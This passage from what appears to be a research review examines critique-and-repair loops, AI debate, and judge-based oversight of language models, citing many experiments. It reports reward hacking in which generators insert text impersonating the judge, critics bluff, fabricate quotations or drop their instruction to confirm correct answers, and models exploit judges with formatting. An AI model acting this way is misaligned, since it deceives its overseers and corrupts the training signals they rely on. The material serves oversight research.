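The fix rate need not fall if each round brings new evidence. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software packages that fail to build, rebuilding the package after each attempt. With GPT-5-mini, it repaired 28.8% of packages in one attempt, 43.4% within two and 53.9% within three. The second attempt therefore fixed 21% of the remaining packages, and the third fixed 19%. A new build log can reveal a fault that an earlier failure had hidden, which may be why the third attempt fixed nearly as large a share as the second.

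### Checks that agents run on their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied error detection separately from repair in ten agents that work through a command line. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. Language models read the records to find when an agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated the agent's work at that point and ran the official grader to determine whether the solution was correct before the agent began checking it.

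| Measure | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Solutions with a reported error that really were wrong | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the checks and really were right | 51.5% |
| Wrong solutions with an exposed error that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

Solutions that passed the checks were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, mainly because the tasks were hard and only 32% of the first solutions were right. The checks passed about 90% of the right solutions and 39% of the wrong ones, so out of 100 solutions, about 29 right ones and 26 wrong ones passed.

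These results cover only the first set of checks after a solution was complete. The agents often kept working, and their average accuracy rose from 31.9% for the first solutions to 57.3% at the end. Finding 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repairing 49.4% of those would fix about 30% of all wrong solutions, raising accuracy by 21 points. The actual gain was 25 points, so later checks probably caught some errors that the first ones had missed.

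Agents differ in whether they are worse at finding their errors or at repairing them. GPT-5.5's checks exposed an error in only 49.6% of its wrong solutions, but it repaired 75.5% of the ones they exposed. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, exposed an error in 69.8% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 23.7% of those. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to find, so GPT-5.5 would gain more from a better critic, and Qwen3.5-9B from getting better at repair.

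### Whether the generator accepts the criticism

Repair succeeds more often when the criticism concerns a single action. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to check each action of a simulated customer-service agent, such as a refund, before it took effect. The agent corrected 82% to 88% of the faulty actions that these critics objected to. Agents trained on examples containing criticism refused to change an action about half as often as agents without that training.

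A high repair rate is of little use if the critic also objects to sound work. When Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a critic without training it, it objected to about two-thirds of valid actions, compared with 15% to 18% for the trained critics. Its criticism lowered the agent's success rate from 31.7% to 22.8%. The trained critics left that rate almost unchanged but made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all four runs rose from 11.5% to 15.9% with one critic and to 19.5% with the other.

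A generator can also ignore sound criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements of the same model on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. One was a pipeline in which a reviewer sent advice to the agent that wrote the answer. The other was a shared discussion in which three agents worked on one answer and all had to approve it.

| | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
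|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| False alarms after which a right answer stayed unchanged | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline had the more accurate reviewer but solved fewer problems than the discussion, because its answering agent ignored most of the useful advice. Ignoring advice also protected the agent's right answers from false alarms, so the pipeline had a low *a* as well as a low *b*. The problems were hard enough to produce many wrong answers, so the discussion's higher fix rate mattered more. But the discussion used about 13 times as many tokens as a single agent that could try again whenever an outside grader rejected its answer.

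Requiring the agent in the pipeline to acknowledge each criticism made it less responsive. Useful criticism then changed its next answer only 17.5% of the time, since the agent could write the acknowledgement without changing the answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models also failed to fully incorporate outside feedback over repeated attempts, and their confidence in their first answer did not predict how much they would improve.

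Other models too readily accept criticism. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. If every round repeated this message and the rates held, accuracy would approach roughly 16% to 21%.

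### New damage from repairs

A repair can remove the reported fault and break something else. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, tracked code that sets up cloud services through up to five repairs, using a program to check it against security rules each time. By a loose count, 24.8% of repairs broke at least one rule, meaning that some part of the code had passed the rule before the repair and some part failed it afterwards. By a strict count, which required a rule to go from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, 5.2% did. The loose count includes cases in which nothing got worse, and the strict count misses partial failures, so the true rate is probably somewhere between the two.

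Under the loose count, repairs that broke a rule changed 2.6 times as much code as repairs that didn't. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that models tend to regenerate a program instead of editing the faulty part, and that test results and error messages often prompt another broad rewrite.

Publishing the best score reached so far can hide this damage, because that score can never fall. In Agyekum and Santos's data, the code passed 83.4% of security checks after the fourth repair but 82.6% after the fifth. The best score fairly represents a system only if the system saves earlier versions and can identify the best one without the answer key. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) adds that the tests a program passes can change even when its pass rate stays steady.

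### A verifier that could not approve anything

A loop that ends only when a verifier approves depends on the verifier working. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records three long runs of a system that searched for a proof about error-correcting codes. The open question was what fraction of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians know only that the limit lies between three-fifths and two-thirds. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had to approve a proof, and the software recorded any technical failure as a refusal.

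In 10 of the 12 reviews, the Claude verifier returned an error or a response that the software could not read. No proof could have passed those reviews, but they looked like ordinary rejections in the records. Withholding approval when a verifier fails and requiring agreement on an open problem are both sensible rules, but together they let one faulty component block every proof without anyone noticing. Xu and colleagues suggest recording failures separately from rejections and alerting the operator.

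Accepting a proof whenever any one verifier approved it would have been worse. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, and all three were presented as solutions to the problem. No expert judged those attempts, but the system's developers could not identify any progress it had made on the question.

The system also kept a library of intermediate results from both proofs and reviews for use in later attempts. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One stated that a certain equation gives 4/9 and not 5/8. The review had used that sentence to point out an arithmetic mistake, but without this context it looked like an established fact about the problem. At least one result of this kind appeared in 174 of the 1,469 answers that provers received from the library. Xu and colleagues did not test whether these results misled the provers, which would require comparing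 searches with and without them.

### What outside feedback changes

Tests can lower *a*, because the system can keep every program that passes and send only the failures back for repair. Their error messages can raise *b*, because they show the generator which line failed or which output was wrong. In Arimbur's experiment, *a* was zero by design, since work on a problem ended once its program passed. If *a* is zero and *b* is constant, accuracy in the model rises towards 100%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed this when they gave models a perfect verifier, which kept every right answer from being changed.

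A perfect verifier needs access to the correct answers. Arimbur's repair loop had that access because it used the same tests that scored the final programs, so the result applies to users who already have tests for everything they want. Incomplete tests don't protect the behavior they leave unchecked. The command-line agents had to choose their own checks, which on average missed almost four in ten wrong solutions.

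A proof checker is stricter, because it tests every inference. In *CAPRI* (2026), a model repaired proofs written in the formal language Isabelle and received the checker's messages after each failed attempt. Allowing several attempts produced more valid repairs than allowing only one, mostly by making the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. Withholding the checker's message before the first attempt made little difference. The experiment could not separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra attempts, so the checker may have helped mainly by identifying valid proofs.

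Retrieved documents offer weaker protection, because a model still has to judge whether a passage supports the claim. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) made agents attach a quotation from a paper's abstract to every claim they called supported. An automatic audit found 21.7% of these links poorly grounded, compared with 25.9% for a model that criticised its own work. The difference could be due to chance, and Eze did not measure whether the claims were true, so the effect on *a* and *b* is unknown.

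### When to stop

Most systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. Based on the model of repeated repair, a more efficient rule would be to skip repair if accuracy is already above *b*/(*a* + *b*), and otherwise to stop once another round would add too little accuracy. In the first example, three rounds raise accuracy from 70% to 85.7%. A fourth adds 1.4 points and takes about as much computation as each earlier round.

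Wang, Wang and colleagues built a system that estimates both rates from earlier runs and uses a separate verifier to score each new answer. On competition mathematics, its stopping rule reduced average token use from about 20,100 to 17,100 without reducing accuracy. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports that quality improves less with each round while resource use rises steadily, and that a single stopping threshold works better than a fixed number of rounds. The best number of rounds also varies with the agent. In the customer-service tests by Saeidi and colleagues, one agent was most consistent with up to three rounds of revision per action and another with up to four.

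Some rules end the loop once the answer stops changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when two successive drafts mean nearly the same thing. This saves money, but a loop can settle on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Eze's system stopped when less than 10% of its claims had changed, and it needed 8.3 model calls per question, compared with 19.5 for three fixed rounds. In 77.5% of runs, however, it stopped with more than 30% of the claims unresolved. Every request for clarification in the test got the reply that there was no more context, so no new evidence arrived, and in 36 of 40 runs nothing changed after the first round.

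A system can run several separate loops of criticism and repair, then take a vote on their final answers. According to *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), most of these answers will eventually be right if each round is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Even when the reverse is true, the vote can succeed if the wrong answers vary so much that none is as common as the right one.

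### Reporting both rates

You can't tell from final accuracy alone whether more rounds will help. Suppose a round raises the number of right answers from 70 to 73 out of 100. It might have fixed 3 wrong answers and broken none, in which case *a* is zero and further rounds could keep adding right answers. Or it might have fixed 17 and broken 14, in which case *a* is 20%, *b* is 57%, and accuracy will level off at about 74%.

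To settle whether criticism converges on correct answers, researchers would need to report *a* and *b* for every round, along with the number of right and wrong answers used to calculate each rate. They should score the answers with a grader that the loop never uses. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) also divides the results by whether the agent that revises and the agent that sends it a message were each right at the start. This separates copying a right answer from finding one that neither agent had. When a critic gives no answer of its own, researchers should instead divide the results by whether its objections were sound.

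The experiment also needs one group of answers that the generator revises without criticism, and another that it replaces with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. Some wrong answers become right whenever a model tries again, so only the part of *b* above those baselines is due to the critic. If the critic's contribution lasted into the third and fourth rounds while *a* stayed low, repeated criticism would be worth the compute. If it disappeared after the first round, one review followed by fresh attempts would be a better use of the same compute.

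## Whether the judge can tell a sound objection from a spurious one

Criticism improves a decision only if the judge accepts sound objections and dismisses spurious ones.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 critic at OpenAI to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors had planted subtle bugs in the code. The critic caught many more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. But the critic also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the planted bug and a nonexistent one.

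Contractors who started from the critic's comments often deleted some of them. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer invented faults, though more than reviews people wrote alone. People can therefore filter out some spurious objections.

It is harder to say how well judges recognise sound objections. The critic also reviewed training examples that one contractor had rated flawless. Contractors who read a critique reporting a problem lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second contractors who had no critique gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the examples rated flawless. The difference is hard to interpret because the critic had already picked out the suspicious cases, and a contractor who believed an invented fault would also have lowered the rating.

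### Debates about a hidden text

Judged debate has worked best when the debaters can show the judge evidence it lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a short story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched the text.

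| Accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations. Mistakes after consultancy usually happened because the judge had failed to draw out the key passages from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that consultants also obscured the relevant evidence in an earlier experiment. An opponent helps because it knows which passages to look for. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

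These judges only had to weigh quotations they knew to be genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this guarantee, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge would have no way to find out.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, three of which involved a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only on those three. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, it helped a little or not at all.

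Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, as in both of these studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge believes the consultant 80% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge is right 74% of the time.

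Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for. The judge was as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. With an opponent present, the judge became much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge that can see the whole problem. A proposer answers a question, and a critic running on the same model says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to argue for a position it rejects. The two exchange arguments for two rounds, and then the judge, a weaker model, decides whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

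The questions were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched a hidden grid.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge can be fairly accurate by approving almost everything. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right answers and for wrong ones. For wrong answers, F1 combines the share that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct.

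In an invented example, a judge reviews 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 scores are 89% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 44%. Another judge approves 72 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 84%, but its F1 scores are 90% and 60%, so its macro-F1 is 75%.

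In the table below, the last two columns give the result after consultancy and then after debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
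| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. About 26% of the first pair's answers were wrong. The judge accepted roughly three in five of those after consultancy and one in three after debate, while rejecting about as many right answers in both cases. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect on the programming problems, so the critic contributed more than extra text.

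The gain for the first pair depends partly on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing example, which lowered the judge's score after consultancy. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more robust estimate.

The researchers propose two conditions for debate to help, one of which is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. This was true of the first three pairs but not of the last two, where the critic and the judge were about equally good. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that more familiar advantage does not predict where debate helps. A further test fits the condition about the critic and the judge. When the researchers replaced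 the first pair's judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge needed less help.

The judge must also check the critic's claims. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which certain sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program tried to build trees for some totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases, found no fault and approved the program. After the critic stated the correct minimum total, the judge worked out a three-point case itself, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

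The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem, where the program printed 4 for an input of zero instead of the correct 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

### Following a good critic

Even in the three successful pairs, the judge may have improved by following a good critic rather than by telling sound objections from spurious ones. With a critic present, each judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic's verdict without reading the argument would have scored about the same.

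The critics also made too few spurious objections to test the judges thoroughly. On the puzzles, they objected to only three right answers. The two judges rejected one right answer between them, so they must have dismissed at least two of those objections. On the programming problems, critics objected to right answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of cases. The first pair's critic objected to about 34 right answers and its judge rejected about 33, but the published totals don't show how many of the rejected answers were ones the critic had objected to.

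Spurious objections are probably more common for code because a judge that cannot run a program may believe a false account of what it does. In one case, the critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program and concluded that it would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated its trace. A false rule for a puzzle is harder to defend because it has to fit several worked examples.

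In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the critic's first assessment. Stopping after that assessment cut the Claude pair's cost per puzzle from about $1.55 to $0.76. Replies may matter more when agents train against a weak judge. In training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that had the last word routinely fabricated quotations and easily swayed the judge. The judge's verdicts improved when the other agent could reply.

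Elasky and colleagues treat their two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the results can't show whether either one alone would be enough. The evidence about checking comes from a single model that read the transcripts and classified what the judge had done, and no person has verified its classifications. The two null results do not rule out gains smaller than about three to five points.

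### Human judges and factual claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments in which 507 people judged which of two statements about science and technology was true. In one example, they had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market, or funded exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable. Participants chose a statement, read a debate or a consultancy session, and chose again. They were told not to consult other sources. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements.

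The main comparison involved far fewer than 507 people, with 92 reading a debate and 80 questioning a consultant who presented only one side. Everyone answered the same question before and after. Among those who read a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), as 19 people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Among those who questioned a consultant, the number fell from 41 to 39. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than among those who read a debate.

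Guessing could produce a score of 53 out of 92. Two other groups strengthen the result because they read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it. Among all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate therefore seems to help people, but they still got about two in five answers wrong.

The researchers also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate. Majority votes among groups of three were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident people more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

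Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, but the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the other models changed little.

Panels of models did not reliably do better than single judges, which is what one would expect if the models' errors are correlated. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, researchers told some members to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. Outvoted members with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted members with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from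 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges were also given different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that some judges met misleading arguments more often than others. A critic that is free to agree mostly objects when something is wrong. In the five pairs, between 3% and 33% of the critics' objections were to correct answers. In the debates about science and technology, one of the two agents always had to defend a false statement, so half of the advocacy was misleading.

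A judge's ability to recognise spurious objections matters little when spurious objections are rare. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of sound objections, but the first accepts 70% of spurious ones and the second only 20% (again with invented numbers). If nine in ten objections are sound, the first judge is right about 75% of them and the second about 80%. If only half are sound, the first is right about 55% and the second still about 80%. The experiment with free critics could therefore make a trusting judge look almost as good as a discerning one.

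The judges also differed in what they could check. A model can test an objection by tracing a few lines of code or comparing a rule with the example grids. Someone reading a debate about aviation policy needs to know some history. In one debate, an agent cited Concorde's commercial flights, while its opponent maintained that nobody had built an aircraft capable of reliable supersonic passenger service. A reader who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but others have only two confident assertions to go on.

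Judges' prior knowledge may also explain why people gained more from debate than most models did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. This would fit the large gains from debates about stories hidden from the judge. The model judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers to be talked out of. But Gemma-3-4B had more to learn than the larger models and lost the most accuracy, so a judge probably also needs to be capable enough to follow the arguments.

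Elasky and colleagues measured improvement by comparing debate with consultancy, while the experiments on factual claims compared the judge's answers before and after debate. Neither study varied the type of task independently of whether critics could choose their positions. Giving the same judges both kinds of task, and letting critics choose their positions in some debates but assigning them in others, would show how much each factor matters.

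### Work without an answer key

Essays and research plans have no single right answer, so nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. Models won more often when they defended the view they had held beforehand, but a separate model rated their arguments against that view as higher in quality. When the debaters took turns, speaking second was an advantage. These results can't show which verdicts were better, but they do show that speaking order influenced the verdicts, even though it has nothing to do with the merits of either side.

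Even when a problem has a final answer, marking only that answer can also be misleading. In a pilot debate on a mathematics problem, described by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer gave the right number but did not prove the claim its solution depended on. The critic accepted the claim anyway. Judged by an answer key, both would have succeeded, although neither had done the work that a reader of the solution would rely on.

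For open-ended work, researchers could instead check the objections. A research plan has no single correct verdict, but specialists can often agree on whether it lacks a control group or depends on data that nobody can collect. Researchers could plant a serious fault in some plans, as the contractors did with ChatGPT's code, and collect other plans with natural faults that specialists have confirmed. Judges would then read each plan with an objection that either identifies the real fault or alleges an equally plausible one that the specialists had ruled out.

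The experiment should measure how often judges accept each kind of objection and whether their reasons identify the fault. It should also vary the share of spurious objections from, say, one in ten to one in two, and use both people and models as judges. A comparison group of judges would review the plans with the same time or computation but without objections.

Suppose judges accept 75% of the sound objections and 70% of the spurious ones (invented numbers). Their verdicts would depend almost entirely on the critic, and only a better critic would improve them. If they still accept 75% of the sound objections but only 20% of the spurious ones, they can use criticism even from an agent trying to mislead them. Researchers should report separately any objections that specialists still disagree about after a full review, because there is no agreed standard for calling a judge wrong about those.

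## Whether training against a critic rewards truth or persuasion

A judge that only reviews finished answers can make mistakes without making later answers worse. In training, however, the generator learns from the judge's verdicts on many thousands of answers, so it can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly. In theory, a critic reduces the reward for this by pointing out flaws the judge would have missed. But the critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge, so it can learn to exploit the same mistakes.

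### How a generator learns to fool its judge

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For work without an answer key, developers can use another model's verdict as the score, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Reward hacking begins when the score rises but the work gets no better. To detect it, researchers choose problems with known answers, keep those answers out of training, and check whether accuracy stalls or falls while the reward rises.

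In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the known solution, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

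Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy left room for a large gap. When the models reasoned normally and got 76% to 88% of the problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. A generator can therefore gain the most reward from fooling its judge on tasks where it usually fails.

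The wrong answers also fooled models that had played no part in the training. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 43.8% of wrong answers before the training and 55.2% after it. The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the generator's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. But it could solve about 93% of those problems itself, and a judge that can't solve the problem needs other help, which a critic is supposed to provide.

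The effect of training against a judge also depends on which lessons carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models 814 times to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Even graders that knew the answers improved the models' answers to new questions by only about one in a hundred. The graders' general habits had much larger effects. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. A Llama model trained on its verdicts refused to name 98% of such capitals it had previously known, although none of those questions were in its training. A grader that favoured long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

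These tests measured recall, and learning a method for solving equations should help with new problems more than learning the name of a capital does. But a style that pleases the judge can work on almost any question, which gives persuasion an advantage in training.

### Training the generator and critic together

In early experiments, researchers trained debaters to defend assigned answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that such training helped judges reach the right verdict. Because the debaters could not choose their answers, the experiment could not show whether they would learn to give better ones.

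Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind by letting the generator choose its answer. They trained one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both generator and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

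The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded the generator for being right.

| Source of the generator's reward | Highest accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. The reported 99.87% probability that debate was better overstates how certain the two-point gain is, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

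The critic helped more after the peak, keeping accuracy near its highest level through many further training steps, whereas accuracy without a critic fell even as the reward kept rising. A developer can stop at the peak only by measuring accuracy, and a developer who could do that wouldn't need an AI judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy without a critic climbs to 73% and then falls to 60%, while the judge's approval rises throughout. A developer who sees only the approval will probably keep the final version. If accuracy with a critic levels off at 75%, the critic raises that developer's final accuracy by 15 points, although the difference between the two peaks is only two points.

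Accuracy lasted longer with a critic because the judge's verdicts took longer to drift from the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured the match between verdicts and truth as a correlation, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. This correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not insert such comments late in training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

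Irving and colleagues worried that debate training might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues had generators and critics from different stages of training play against one another. They saw no clear cycles. The generator seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic about 25% of the way through.

A further experiment weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then gave less protection, but adding a rebuttal from the generator made the judge's verdicts more stable and raised the generator's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and one critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because its performance was already holding up.

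The rewards also overrode the agents' instructions. A generator prompted to give wrong answers still reached about the usual peak accuracy during training. The critic's standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often followed it early in training but rarely did late in training, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the answer.

Methods other than a critic can also reduce reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to fool a small judge by adding brackets and web-formatting tags to its answers. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour reduced this, as did penalising steep gradients, which indicate that small changes to the model would change the reward sharply. Kenton and colleagues did not compare debate with the gradient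 penalty, so it is unclear whether a critic would offer more protection for the same resources.

### What the critic learned

The same experiments give good reason to doubt that rewarding a critic for winning will teach it to be truthful. In early runs without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. The researchers report in their summary that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

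Even with limits, the critic often used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the judge was weak, the critic bluffed, as described in the previous section.

Kenton and colleagues accept a somewhat dishonest critic because they would discard it after training and use only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. Tolerating false objections is reasonable if they only force the generator to write sounder and clearer solutions, but less so if they teach it to avoid correct solutions that are easy to attack. A tight word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

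To test whether the critic could have done better, the researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with the known answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The difficulty seems to have been persuading this judge, which may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

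Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Written-out steps can help a careful critic, but making the generator divide its solution into short numbered steps did not protect this judge from persuasion. The format lowered the generator's peak accuracy and was followed by a worse decline, perhaps because it interfered with the generator's reasoning.

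In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the generator performed no better than having no critic, or worse, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the two must train together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. Instead of training the models, they drew many responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini and selected the ones that did best with the judge. Optimising the critic as well as the generator added no measurable benefit on programming, puzzles and formal proofs, but more rounds of debate did make the judge harder to exploit.

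Selection can find only behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, but during training a generator can gradually develop new tricks, including ones that a fixed critic has never learned to expose. This may explain why a fixed critic was enough for Gould and colleagues but not for Kenton and colleagues, though the models and tasks also differed.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of proposed solutions rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed and criticised solutions to hard competition problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. Training with a critic led to higher accuracy on new problems than training without one, but lower accuracy than training with the known answers. When the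 same Qwen model was the judge, the methods performed about equally well, since it could already classify the answers almost perfectly.

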